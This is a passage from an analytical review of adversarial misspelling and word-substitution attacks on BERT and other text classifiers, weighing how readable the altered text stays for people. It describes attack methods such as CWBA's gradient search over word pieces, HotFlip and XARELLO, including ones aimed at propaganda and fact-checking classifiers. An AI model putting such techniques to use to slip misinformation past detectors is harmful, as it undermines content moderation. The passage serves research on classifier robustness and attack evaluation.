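### Length, frequency and context

Long misspelt words are easier to read when the damage is small, because they keep more of their letters after a swap of one word piece and fewer other words resemble them. A single change to a short word often produces another real word, as in Davis's example of "salt" and "slat", and he notes that people find such confusable words harder to read. "Meace" has so many neighbours partly because it has only five letters.

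White and colleagues found in their 2008 study that a swap in a rare word slowed readers more than a swap in a common one. This is a disadvantage for the attacker, because word-piece swaps mostly affect rare words, which readers are worst at repairing. Readers could also mistake the misspelt word for a more common one, such as "vacations" instead of "vocations", because the common word probably comes to mind more easily.

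Context helps people read misspelt words, as the 2003 paragraph shows, but it helps most when the other words are intact and the content is predictable. The students in Rayner and colleagues' study could rely on simple sentences, such as one about a boy who couldn't solve a problem and asked for help. XARELLO does nothing to preserve this context. It often changes several words in a sentence, and if "hypoclipically" appears next to other replaced words, readers have less context to help them identify it.

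Context can even mislead readers who rely on it to interpret a misspelt word. In "continuing to slow and badn", the verb "slow" makes an improvement seem more likely than a deterioration.

### How attack papers use Rawlinson

Researchers who design attacks on text classifiers have cited Rawlinson for several kinds of misspelling, some of which differ greatly from what he tested.

*Mischief*, a 2020 paper by Adrian de Wynter, comes closest to the 2003 paragraph. Its program, also called Mischief, follows the same rule of shuffling a word's interior letters and leaving the first and last in place, so Davis's objections also apply to it. A random shuffle can move letters a long way in a long word, whereas the 11% loss of reading speed in the 2006 experiment came from swapping only neighbouring letters. Mischief's output should be readable in many cases, although the order of the middle letters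 still matters.

In 2019, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton cited both Rawlinson and Davis when they set limits for an attacker in a paper about defending classifiers against misspellings. Their attacker may edit only the interior of a word and must leave words of fewer than four letters alone. Within these limits, it can

- swap two neighbouring letters,
- drop a letter,
- add a letter, or
- replace a letter with one that is next to it on the keyboard.

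Rawlinson's findings best support swapping letters. For the word "problem", a swap preserves 20 of the 21 letter pairs, while dropping or replacing a letter preserves 15. Adding a letter preserves all 21, but this simple count ignores any confusion the extra letter causes. The limits are sensible because they exclude changes to the first letter, which are the hardest to read past. Rawlinson studied shuffled letters, so separate evidence is needed on whether people can read words with a replaced letter.

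*HotFlip* (2018), by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, cites Rawlinson for the view that readers will probably still understand the altered text, but its attack is further removed from Rawlinson's work. The program uses white-box access to find the letter whose replacement will harm the classifier most. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" makes the classifier move a news item about a South African township from world news to science and technology. Neither part of the popular rule applies here, because the attack replaces a letter instead of rearranging the letters, and the letter it replaces is the last one. Most people could probably still read "mooP", but they would be relying on the three intact letters and the context, a phrase about optimism.

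Przybyła and colleagues cite Huebert and Cleary, not Rawlinson, but they face the same difficulty. XARELLO has no rule that protects exterior letters, and one action can replace several letters at once. When the first piece of a word changes, as in "poiseding" for "reeling", the research on letter position predicts that readers will have serious trouble. When only a middle piece changes, readers are more likely to recover the word than if the same number of letters had changed at the beginning, because both ends are intact. Measuring how often readers succeed would take experiments in which people try to correct attacked words.

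## Why the classifier misjudges a word that people can read

A person who reads "hypoclipically" sees 12 of the 14 letters of "hypocritically" in their original order. A BERT classifier receives a list of numbers instead of letters, one for each word piece, and a single wrong letter can replace every number that stood for a word. This explains how a word that people read easily can be hard for a classifier. It doesn't fully explain why the label changes, because many sentences would deserve the same label even without the word.

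### From "assembly" to "asssembly"

*LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the tokenizers of large language models. "Assembly" is a single token, but if someone types a third "s", the tokenizer may split "asssembly" into "ass" and "sembly".

Suppose this happens to "assembly" in the sentence "The assembly rejected the budget". The model looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, a long row of numbers, for every entry in the vocabulary. During training, sentences about parliaments and factories shaped the vector for "assembly". When the word is misspelt, the model instead looks up "ass", whose vector comes from quite different sentences, and then "sembly".

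"Sembly" is a poor substitute because the model has hardly ever seen it. Byte pair encoding builds long tokens out of shorter ones, so "sembly" entered the vocabulary as a step on the way to "assembly". Once the longer token existed, the shorter one had almost no further use. Sun and colleagues look for such leftovers by calculating how often a token still appears on its own:

share = F₁ ÷ (F₁ + F₂)

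F₁ counts the token's appearances by itself in a large collection of text, and F₂ counts its appearances inside longer tokens. If "sembly" appeared alone 20 times and inside longer tokens 9,980 times (invented figures), its share would be 0.2%. The researchers also require that a leftover's neighbours be predictable, so that useful pieces such as "re" don't count as leftovers. By this definition, leftovers make up 4% to 10% of the Latin-alphabet tokens in six widely used vocabularies. A model has few chances to learn good vectors for them, and misspellings are one of the few things that produce them.

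The misspelling then affects how the model represents the other words. In each layer, the model recalculates every token's vector using information from other tokens. BERT uses the tokens on both sides, so the vectors for the first "The", "rejected" and "budget" all change. A model that reads from left to right, such as GPT-2, passes the change only to later tokens. The extra token also moves everything after it one position along.

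Finally, the classifier condenses the text into one vector and calculates a raw score for each label. With two labels, only the difference d between the scores matters:

p(propaganda) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

When an attack replaced "Despite" with "Given" in the sentence about the Trump administration, the probability of propaganda fell from 94.76% to 45.35%, and d fell from 2.9 to −0.2. The label flips when d passes zero, whatever caused the change. A classifier of this type has no output for "unreadable word", so it must assign one of its usual labels to every vector.

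### Similar spelling, different vectors

BERT's table of vectors has a row for each entry, and two entries that differ by one letter are as separate as any other two. Although "loral" and "local" look alike to people, nothing guarantees that their vectors are close. Training brings the vectors together only if the two entries appear in similar contexts.

Even a model that reads letters can go wrong. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a news classifier that builds a vector for each word from its characters. They changed one letter at a time and looked up which words had the closest vectors to the result:

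| Original word | Altered word | Closest words in the model |
|---|---|---|
| local | loral | moral, Moral, coral, morals |
| talk | taln | tall, tale, tales, talent |
| ships | hips | dips, hops, lips, hits |
| lowered | owered | powered, empowered, owed, overpowered |
| actor | actr | act, acting, actress, acts |

The table shows that this model places words by spelling, but not always next to the right one. It doesn't show how often the original word is missing from the five closest, because the researchers chose examples in which it was. "Actr" keeps some of its meaning, since its neighbours "acting" and "actress" are related to "actor", while "loral" ends up among words unrelated to "local". A reader would use the rest of the sentence to choose between "local", "moral" and "coral".

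The way a word-piece model's tokenizer splits the misspelling also matters. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) studied typing errors in a BERT trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. In one sentence, "inspire" became "inspird", which BERT's tokenizer split into "ins", "pi" and "rd". Other errors leave most of a word intact. "Robustnesss" becomes "robust", "ness" and "s", and the first two pieces match those of the correct spelling. The researchers think this is why inserted letters did the least harm of the errors they tried. Hitting a neighbouring key, as when "own" becomes "0wn", did the most.

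Their program used gradients, which measure how strongly a small change to each token's vector would affect the model's error. It then put typing errors into the words with the largest gradients, the smallest gradients, or into random words. For each word, it tried several errors and stopped if one changed the label. These are the classifier's accuracies:

| Errors allowed per sentence | Most influential words | Random words | Least influential words |
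|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 60.8% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

One error in a well-chosen word harmed the classifier's performance more than ten errors in randomly chosen words. The figures in the first column level off because the program kept changing words it had already misspelt, while the random version went on to misspell new ones.

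The researchers suggest that BERT is so sensitive because a misspelling changes how it splits a word into pieces. To test this, they gave the same altered sentences to two older networks that use whole-word vectors, one of which also had information about letters. After five errors, the network with letter information lost 9.3 points of accuracy, the one without it lost 9.6 and BERT lost 39.3. They conclude that letter information helps, but a difference of 0.3 points is very weak support. BERT's far larger loss doesn't prove that the changed splits are the cause either, because the program chose the errors specifically to fool BERT.

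### A gradient search for word pieces

An attacker with white-box access can directly exploit the way a misspelling changes how a word is split into pieces. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes CWBA, an attack program that misspells words by replacing word pieces. The model has no separate vectors for letters, so CWBA can't calculate which letter to change and works on pieces instead.

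CWBA has three steps:

1. It ranks the words in the text by their gradients and takes the most influential ones, starting with two and adding more, up to 15, if the attack fails.
2. It splits each chosen word into at least three pieces. It takes the longest vocabulary piece it can find in the first half of the word as the beginning, does the same in the second half for the ending, and leaves the normal tokenizer to split the middle.
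3. It searches for new middle pieces that lead the classifier to the wrong label.

CWBA splits the word in an unusual way before searching because the misspelling will break it into pieces anyway. For example, BERT's tokenizer keeps "boston" whole but cuts "bosfon" into "bo", "sf" and "on". If CWBA searched with the original single token, its input would be quite unlike the one the classifier eventually receives.

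The search needs a trick, because a word piece can't change gradually into another one. CWBA temporarily replaces the piece with a weighted mixture of all the pieces in the vocabulary:

mixed vector = sum over all pieces j of (weight of j × vector of j)

The weights can change by small amounts, so the program can calculate which changes would harm the classifier most. It repeats this for 300 rounds and then takes a real piece from the mixture. A mixture might fool the classifier even when no single piece in it does, so during the search the program also tests the piece with the highest weight.

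It measures its progress by this loss:

loss = max(o_right − o_wrong + 7, 0)

Here o_right is the raw score of the correct label and o_wrong is the highest raw score of any other label. CWBA is designed to produce a confident mistake rather than a narrow one, since the loss reaches zero only when a wrong label leads by 7. With that lead, the classifier rates the wrong label about 1,100 times as probable as the correct one.

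Two penalties keep the new piece close to the old. For the visual penalty, Liu and colleagues made an image of every piece in the Helvetica typeface and used an image-recognition network to turn the images into vectors. The penalty grows with the distance between the two images' vectors, so "ll" can become "11" at little cost. The length penalty grows with the difference in the number of characters. The program minimises

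total = loss + 0.1 × visual penalty + 2 × length penalty

Unlike XARELLO, CWBA always keeps a word's first and last letters, because it replaces only the middle. In one Yelp review, CWBA changed "rock" to "robk", "rings" to "riigs", "baby" to "bacy" and "stating" to "staging", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative. In a news item, it altered two words, including "economy" to "econ0my", and the label changed from business to science and technology. Liu and colleagues also had people label and correct such texts.

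The researchers tested the attack on 1,000 items from each of four collections. On AG News, a collection of short news items, the BERT classifier was right 95.1% of the time before the attack:

| Attack | Access | Unit changed | Accuracy left | Queries | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWBA | white-box | word pieces | 3.2% | 6.1 | 17.3 |
| GBDA | white-box | tokens | 3.5% | 5.8 | 76.3 |
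| BERT-ATTACK | black-box | words | 10.6% | 213 | 83.4 |
| DeepWordBug | black-box | characters | 23.7% | 319 | 23.4 |

On the other three collections, CWBA left between 4.0% and 6.9%. The query counts understate how often the white-box attacks run the model, because they can't include the 300 rounds of optimisation, each of which also runs it. A change like "econ0my" takes only one edit, so an average of 17.3 edits means a typical altered item contains several damaged words.

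Removing the penalties lowered the classifier's accuracy only slightly further, to 2.4%, but more than doubled the edit distance, to 37.8. For most influential words, there seems to be a look-alike that works nearly as well as the most damaging piece in the vocabulary. This suggests that an attack can succeed without making a word unreadable.

CWBA also worked against three other pretrained models, all of which use subword tokenizers but with different vocabularies. On AG News, it reduced accuracy to 2.8% for ALBERT, 4.6% for XLNet and 7.5% for RoBERTa.

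### When the tokenizer splits the word again

CWBA searches over sequences of pieces, but it sends the classifier text. The tokenizer then splits this text from scratch and may not find the same pieces. For example, if CWBA builds "boslon" from "bo", "sl" and "on", a tokenizer that takes the longest match at the start of the word may split it into "bos" and "lon". The classifier would then receive two pieces that the attack had never tested.

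CWBA's preference for long beginnings and endings is meant to reduce this problem. BERT's vocabulary contains all 26 single letters as continuation pieces and 438 of the 676 possible two-letter ones, but only 1,438 of the 17,576 possible three-letter ones and a tiny share of longer strings. So adding a neighbouring letter to a long piece rarely produces another entry in the vocabulary.

Even so, the tokenizer split 31.2% of the altered words differently from how CWBA had built them. Liu and colleagues report that this caused only 3% of attacks to fail. They attribute 35% of all failures to the new splits and the other 65% to searches that did not find good enough pieces. If these percentages describe the same attacks, about 8.6% of attacks failed in total.

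The low failure rate may mean that the new pieces hardly matter and the attack works simply by destroying the original token, since "bo", "sl", "on" and "bos", "lon" are equally useless for recognising "boston". But there are two other possible reasons. CWBA aims for a wrong label that leads by a wide margin, so an attack can lose some of its effect and still succeed. It also usually alters several words in a text, so a different split in one of them needn't undo the attack. Liu and colleagues don't report how far the new splits reduced the margin, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

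XARELLO largely avoids the problem because it learns from the classifier's response to the finished text. If the tokenizer splits "hypoclipically" in an unexpected way, the reward already reflects the split.

### A lost word or too much reliance on it

A misspelling can flip a label for two reasons. The classifier may no longer recognise the word, so it lacks information that a reader still has. Or it may rely too heavily on that word, even though the rest of the sentence should be enough to settle the label. Both can be true of the same sentence, but they need different remedies. A better spell checker would help the classifier recognise the word, but it would not fix a classifier that also changes its decision when the word is replaced with a correctly spelt synonym.

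CWBA's results show that the choice of word is crucial. The classifier's accuracy on AG News was 3.2% when CWBA attacked influential words and 54.2% when it attacked random ones. The typing-error study found the same pattern in film reviews, where accuracy was 69.0% after an error in the most influential word and 91.7% after one in the least influential. Some words should influence a classifier strongly, so this pattern doesn't prove that the classifiers rely on them too much. If a review says only that a film is "inspiring", a person who couldn't read that word couldn't tell the reviewer's opinion either.

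To find out whether the word is lost, one could extend I(w), BERT-ATTACK's measure of how far the correct label's score o_y falls when a word w in a sentence S is blanked out. The same calculation works for a misspelling:

M(w) = o_y(S) − o_y(S with w misspelt)

If M is about as large as I, misspelling the word has the same effect as removing it. If M is smaller, the classifier still gets some evidence from the misspelt word. If M is larger, the new pieces must be pushing the decision towards another label, as the piece "ass" might in a classifier for offensive language.

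This comparison can't show whether the classifier's reliance on the word was reasonable. For that, people would have to label the same sentences with the word blanked out:

| People's label without the word | Classifier's label without the word | Classifier's label with the word misspelt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Changed | Changed | It relied too heavily on the word |
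| Changed | Changed | Changed | The sentence needs the word, and the classifier couldn't read it |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed | The new pieces misled it |

Neither CWBA's designers nor the typing-error study report such a test. There is indirect evidence for each explanation, though.

The effect of swapping "Despite" for "Given" suggests that the classifier relies too heavily on single words. Both are ordinary English words, so no word was lost to misspelling, and the text still contained "hysteria", which justified the propaganda label. BERT-ATTACK succeeds with real words, so this weakness doesn't depend on broken tokens. DeepWordBug, which tries to turn important words into unknown ones, flipped far fewer decisions than BERT-ATTACK in the 2023 benchmark. Przybyła and colleagues conclude that an attack sometimes has to change a whole word to flip the label. The two programs also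 search differently, so the gap between their results doesn't measure how much harm a lost word does.

The damage also depends on which tokens replace the originals. In *How Perturbations Propagate* (September 2026), Chan, Liu and colleagues replaced tokens in Wikipedia text and measured how well GPT-2 could predict each following token. In one version, they used gradients to choose the most harmful replacements, as HotFlip does. In the other, they put random tokens in the same positions. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, perplexity rose from about 50 to 123 for random replacements and to 217 for chosen ones (converted here from the average log-likelihoods). Both versions removed the same original tokens, so the difference came from the replacements.

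This test measured text prediction, not classification, and the researchers could replace whole tokens with any others in the vocabulary. XARELLO chooses from only 20 candidates per position, but it also selects replacements for their effect on the classifier, so its new pieces are unlikely to be neutral.

### Larger classifiers

A larger model has been trained on more text, including more misspellings, so it might be harder to fool. Przybyła and colleagues tested this in their benchmark by fine-tuning models of different sizes for the same four tasks. The next table gives the BODEGA score of the best of eight attacks in the targeted setting. A higher score means the classifier is more vulnerable.

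| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | GEMMA 2B | GEMMA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

According to the paper's summary, attacks on GEMMA were up to 27% more successful than those on BERT. This maximum comes from the fact-checking task, where the scores were 0.52 for GEMMA and 0.41 for BERT. The 7B model's score was only 6% higher than BERT's on propaganda, and it was 46% lower on partisan news. In the untargeted setting, the 7B model was also less vulnerable than BERT on propaganda (0.44 against 0.50).

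The table does show that greater accuracy doesn't guarantee greater robustness. On fact-checking, GEMMA 7B was the most accurate of the four models, with an F-score of 0.97 to BERT's 0.94, but it was easier to attack than BERT. Przybyła and colleagues don't identify the cause. The models differ in more than size, because the researchers fine-tuned GEMMA with a memory-saving method that trains a small number of added weights and stores the others less precisely.

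These scores are weak evidence about non-words because most of the eight attacks replace whole words. XARELLO relies heavily on word pieces, so its results are more relevant. On propaganda, it did better against the 2B version of GEMMA than against BERT. The larger model therefore gave no protection from this attack on that task.

### Tokenizer choice and model size

GEMMA and BERT differ in their tokenizers, training data and design, so it is hard to say what causes any gap in their results. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) removed most of these differences by training 14 language models with the same design, mix of training texts and starting values, but a different existing tokenizer for each. Each model has about a billion parameters, not counting its table of vectors.

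They then tested the models on easy multiple-choice questions, such as completing "The capital of France is", and on altered versions of them. Native speakers of five languages wrote the alterations, which include spelling mistakes, typing errors and unusual characters. The researchers measured the relative loss of accuracy:

relative drop = (accuracy on original − accuracy on altered) ÷ accuracy on original

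If a model answers 90% of the original questions correctly, a drop of 0.04 leaves it at 86.4% and a drop of 0.18 at 73.8%. These are some of the results:

| Tokenizer | English spelling and grammar errors | English typing errors and other noise | Average over all alterations and languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| TokenMonster | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
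| mBERT | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Tekken | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

ByT5 treats every byte as a token instead of using word pieces, so each plain English letter is one token. The misspelling "asssembly" has the same eight tokens as "assembly" plus one more. This probably explains why ByT5 lost the least accuracy on English spelling and grammar errors. mBERT, a multilingual relative of BERT that uses WordPiece, lost almost three times as much.

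On noisy English text, however, ByT5 did no better than GPT-2 or Tekken. TokenMonster had the smallest average drop, but it was also less accurate than others on the unaltered questions. The general part of the benchmark starts from only 40 questions per language, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between tokenizers probably mean little. HotFlip is another reason for caution, because it fooled a classifier that read letters, though it is a harder test than accidental misspellings because it calculates which letter to change.

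Altıntaş and colleagues also trained models of three sizes with the same tokenizer, the one from Llama-3.2. The average drop was 0.26 at 300 million parameters, 0.26 at a billion and 0.22 at 7 billion. They conclude that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than the model's size. This may be too strong for misspelt words, because they note an exception for noise, the category that contains typing errors. They also cite a 2024 study by Chai and colleagues, which found that larger models are less sensitive to typing errors but not immune to them.

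Chan and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. The larger models predicted altered text better, but they also predicted the original text better. The extra harm from chosen replacements, compared with random ones, is a way to check whether size protects against an attacker. At a 5% replacement rate, this extra harm was 0.57 on the researchers' log-likelihood scale for the smallest GPT-2, 0.60 for the largest, and 0.59 and 0.56 for the two Qwen models. Choosing the replacements therefore gave an attacker about the same advantage at every size tested, although none of these models is large.

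Typing errors were especially disruptive in this study. Errors in 5% of characters raised GPT-2's perplexity from about 50 to 368, three times the figure for replacing 5% of tokens at random. Much of this gap may arise because one rate counts characters and the other counts tokens. If every letter has a 5% chance of being wrong, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing an error, so the typing errors damage far more than 5% of the words.

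The researchers also compared the network's internal vectors before and after each change. Typing errors and random character changes produced the least similar vectors. But the comparison matches tokens by position, and a misspelling that adds a token shifts all the later ones. When "assembly" becomes "asssembly", for example, the vector for "rejected" in the original is compared with the vector for "sembly" in the altered text. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixes two effects, so the result doesn't show how differently the model treats the sentence.

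### Reading a text and classifying it

GEMMA in the BODEGA benchmark is a large language model, but Przybyła and colleagues trained it only to output a label. The evidence suggests that large models do much better when asked to read a text and answer a question about it.

In the *LiteToken* study, Sun and colleagues altered 10,000 questions so that each contained a misspelling or an odd character that produced a leftover token like "sembly". They picked alterations that should be particularly confusing for the two models they tested, but both models answered nearly as well as before. On a scale of 0 to 100 for how well the answers matched the correct ones, Qwen-3-8B's score fell by 1.78 points to 79.66, and the larger Qwen-3-32B's fell by 0.98 to 83.12.

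The typing-error study also tested a 2020 version of BERT fine-tuned to find answers in a passage. By comparison, its score on the same kind of scale fell from 88.2 to 45.9 after one error in the question's most influential word. Even an error in the least influential word lowered the score to 67.6.

Model size can't explain the whole gap between a loss of 1 or 2 points and a loss of 20 to 40. The two studies used different questions. More importantly, the BERT study tried several errors and kept the most harmful, whereas the Qwen models were given alterations that nobody had tested on them first. An average loss of 1.78 points shows that such misspellings seldom matter, but an attacker who can try hundreds of them on one question might still find one that does. *TokSuite* mentions a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that looked for such cases. They joined two tokens to form a different existing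 token, which degraded the performance of leading language models, especially in Chinese.

There are also reasons to expect a real difference between the two uses. Fine-tuning rewards a classifier only for correct labels on its training texts, most of which are correctly spelt, so it can succeed by learning which words go with which label, without working out what a damaged word was. A large model answering a question can use the rest of the text and what it has learned about the subject, and its vast training data includes spelling mistakes.

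The fact-checking systems that Bethany and colleagues tested come closest to a large model used as a judge under attack, and older attacks rarely fooled them. But those attacks had to prepare their texts on a substitute model, which is harder than training against the target itself, as XARELLO does. A fairer comparison would fine-tune one copy of a large model to detect propaganda, prompt another copy to do so without fine-tuning, and train XARELLO against each.

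## Whether readers keep the meaning and notice the change

Whether an altered text keeps its meaning and whether readers notice the change need separate tests, because an attack can succeed at one and fail at the other. CWBA's "econ0my" is easy to understand but also easy to spot. In an example from *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, BERT-ATTACK changed "sleipnir has eight legs" to "sleipnir has six legs" (Sleipnir is a horse in Norse myth). The new sentence is normal English, but it contradicts the original. Several studies with human readers have run only one of the two tests.

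For years, tests with human readers were small. Dyrmishi and colleagues list how many people judged the results in 15 papers on text attacks. BERT-ATTACK had three judges, TextFooler two and DeepWordBug none. The largest group, 297 people, judged TextBugger's typing errors, but they rated the naturalness of single words rather than sentences.

### Reading and repairing CWBA's misspellings

The test closest to XARELLO's non-words is the one for CWBA, because that program also swaps pieces inside words. Liu and colleagues took 100 sentences from each of four collections and had three people judge each set. The judges labelled the original and the attacked texts, then tried to find the altered words and correct them:

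| Collection | Labels right, original | Labels right, attacked | Altered words found | Altered words corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS (flight enquiries) | 97.2% | 94.5% | 99.1% | 93.3% |
| SNIPS (spoken commands) | 96.3% | 92.1% | 97.8% | 90.5% |
| Yelp (reviews) | 91.2% | 82.2% | 92.4% | 83.1% |
| AG News (news items) | 90.3% | 80.8% | 93.4% | 82.4% |

In ATIS and SNIPS, the task is to tag words such as city names, and the first two columns are probably F-scores. (Liu and colleagues' text names DBPedia as one of the four collections, where their table has Yelp.)

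The same attack cut BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 3.2%, while the judges' accuracy fell by 9.5 points. The attack therefore harmed the classifier far more than it harmed the judges, but CWBA chooses its changes to fool BERT, so the gap doesn't show how BERT and people compare as readers in general.

The misspellings still roughly doubled the judges' error rate on news items, from 9.7% to 19.2%, and on reviews, from 8.8% to 17.8%. The judges did better on the flight enquiries and commands, where CWBA altered only one or two words. A typical attacked news item or review contains 17 or 18 edits, and Liu and colleagues attribute the lower rates of finding and correcting words to this larger number.

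The correction rate of 82.4% seems to apply to single words, and a text often contains several damaged ones. If a news item has five, and a reader corrects each independently with that probability, the chance of restoring all five is 0.824⁵, or 38%. The judges still labelled 80.8% of these items correctly, so they evidently didn't need every word to tell business news from sport. A word that a reader can't restore matters more in propaganda detection, because the label may depend on that word alone.

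The judges found nearly all the altered words, but they knew there were some to find, so the rates in the fourth column are probably higher than they would be for someone reading the news. The rates also don't show whether the judges would have thought a machine or a careless typist had made the changes. Some of CWBA's changes put digits or symbols into words, as in "Fr€nch", and these are easier to notice than a wrong letter.

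XARELLO's non-words may be harder for readers to correct than CWBA's, because XARELLO neither protects the ends of words nor penalises pieces that look different from the original. Some of its non-words are near-copies that resemble CWBA's output, such as "meace", but others, such as "badn" and "nowredibly", do not. Liu and colleagues don't mention whether a judge who corrected a text had already labelled its original. If so, remembering the original would have made correction easier.

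### How much meaning whole-word replacements lose

XARELLO also replaces whole words, and the evidence on that kind of change is less favourable to an attacker. Dyrmishi and colleagues showed film and business reviews to 378 adults, who labelled each one positive or negative. Each person saw five original reviews and five altered by an attack, one at a time and never two versions of the same review. They labelled 88.78% of the original reviews and 71.86% of the altered ones correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

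Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked about single replacements instead of whole texts. They showed crowd workers in the United States and Britain 100 short fragments per attack, before and after the change, with the new word highlighted. The workers rated the claim that the change preserved the fragment's meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). The two studies have four attacks in common:

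| Attack | Source of the replacements | Reviews that people labelled correctly | Average rating of a change | Changes rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | similar word vectors | 85.9% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | a thesaurus-like database | 74.8% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-ATTACK | masked language model | 71.1% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | masked language model | 55.4% | 1.85 | 3% |

Both studies rank the attacks in the same order, with those that use masked language models last. CLARE, a third attack of this kind, did no better than BAE in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey. Masked language models produce words that fit the context, but Hauser and colleagues point out that a word can fit without preserving the meaning. XARELLO gets its candidates from the same kind of model, so it probably has the same weakness.

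The two studies disagree widely about how much survives. For TextFooler, Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants labelled 85.9% of the altered reviews correctly, nearly as many as of the originals. Hauser and colleagues estimate that only about 4% of its successful attacks are valid. They call an attack valid if every replacement in it preserves the meaning, and calculate the probability as

P(valid attack) = sum over i of [P(the attack changes i words) × vⁱ]

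where v is the share of replacements that workers rated at 5 or higher. With v at 0.24, as for TextFooler, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. With two words the chance is 5.8%, and with three 1.4%. The result for BAE was about 1%, which gives the paper's headline claim that 96% to 99% of these attacks fail to preserve meaning.

Nobody counted those failures directly, because the workers never rated a complete attacked text. The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate generous to the attacks, since a reader who sees several changes is less likely to accept the whole text. But their definition is strict, because one loose synonym disqualifies a long review whose message is otherwise intact.

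Most of the gap probably arises because a text can keep its label after losing some of its meaning. In a data set from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "the film is hampered by its predictable plot and paper thin supporting characters" to "the film is restrained by its predictable conspiring and paper lean favours qualities". Readers can still tell that the reviewer disliked the film, so the original label still applies, but the criticism of the characters is gone. Hauser and colleagues' question is more relevant to an attacker who wants to spread a specific claim, while the answer to Dyrmishi and colleagues' question determines whether the classifier's new label is wrong.

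Hauser and colleagues suspect that the attacks' designers reported better results because of how they posed the question. People asked whether two long documents are similar will probably say yes if only a few words differ, whereas workers who see the changed words highlighted have to judge the change itself.

### A competition that people would have ranked the other way

In the clearest case of human judges contradicting an automatic ranking, the ranking came from InCrediblAE, the public competition that used the BODEGA score. Six teams submitted attacks on misinformation classifiers. Przybyła and colleagues drew 100 successful examples from each team and had people compare them with the originals. All 600 pairs came from attacks on an adversarially trained classifier in the fact-checking task.

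One competitor and one organiser judged whether the altered text in each pair preserved the original meaning, changed it, or made no sense. Another organiser settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa for the first two judges was 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so the decision was often debatable.

The next table shows the results alongside the teams' automatic scores. The first score is the average over the whole competition, and the next two come from the test that supplied the pairs.

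| Team | Main method | BODEGA score, average | Decisions changed | Semantic score | Meaning preserved, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | several word-replacement attacks | 0.75 | 100% | 0.82 | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | masked language model | 0.71 | 100% | 0.84 | 7% |
| TurQUaz | look-alike characters, split words | 0.49 | 100% | 0.75 | 62% |
| Palöri | masked language model, synonyms | 0.48 | 100% | 0.68 | 14% |
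| MMU_NLP | look-alike characters, similar words | 0.38 | 68% | 0.78 | 96% |
| SINAI | look-alike characters | 0.35 | 50% | 0.89 | 99% |

The team with the best automatic score came fifth out of six with the human judges, and the team with the worst came first. Only the two teams in the middle kept their positions. With 100 examples per team, chance could easily explain the differences between 7%, 11% and 14%, but not the gap between these three teams and the top two.

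The sample contained only successful attacks, which favours SINAI, whose program failed on half of the texts in this test. Multiplying the success rate by the share of examples that kept their meaning gives about 65% for MMU_NLP, 62% for TurQUaz and 50% for SINAI, compared with 14%, 11% and 7% for the others. MMU_NLP would rank first on this combined measure, but the leaders on automatic scoring would still be near the bottom.

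The semantic score, which a model called BLEURT computes, is part of the problem. It was higher for TextTrojaners (0.84) than for MMU_NLP (0.78), although people found that TextTrojaners preserved the meaning in 7% of its examples and MMU_NLP in 96%. Fact-checking is especially hard for such a measure because changing "1990" to "1991" barely changes the text but can make a true claim false. Przybyła and colleagues found that OpenFact had often altered times and places in this way. TextTrojaners chose replacements that suited the context without regard to the original word, and sometimes deleted words, leaving nonsense.

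This matters for XARELLO, which had its best automatic results on fact-checking. Its semantic score against BERT was 0.800, slightly below those of OpenFact and TextTrojaners in the table. The competition shows that an attack can score 0.8 on this task even when about nine in ten of its examples lose the original meaning. The victim models differ, however, and XARELLO's examples may be better than those of the other two.

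SINAI and MMU_NLP got high marks, but both teams relied largely on homoglyphs (lookalike characters, such as "1" for "l"), so their marks don't show that readers can understand word-piece non-words. A homoglyph preserves the shape of the original word, whereas a reader who sees "vassations" has to work out what it replaced. Changes to the surface of a text can also make it unreadable. TurQUaz inserted spaces into words, and the judges placed many of its examples in the "no sense" category.

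Unlike ordinary readers, the judges also saw the original next to the altered text, with the differences highlighted. Someone who sees "vocations" beside "vassations" knows the intended word and can easily decide that the meaning is the same. The test therefore did not measure whether a reader could recover the original from the altered text alone.

For the same reason, it couldn't measure whether anyone would notice the change. Przybyła and colleagues nevertheless take SINAI's 99% as a sign that homoglyphs can deceive the eye. That may be true, since many homoglyphs are hard to see, but judges who saw the characters highlighted can't confirm it. The researchers acknowledge that readers may refuse to engage with a message that looks distorted, and that the competition didn't directly evaluate this.

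### Whether misspellings look more human than odd synonyms

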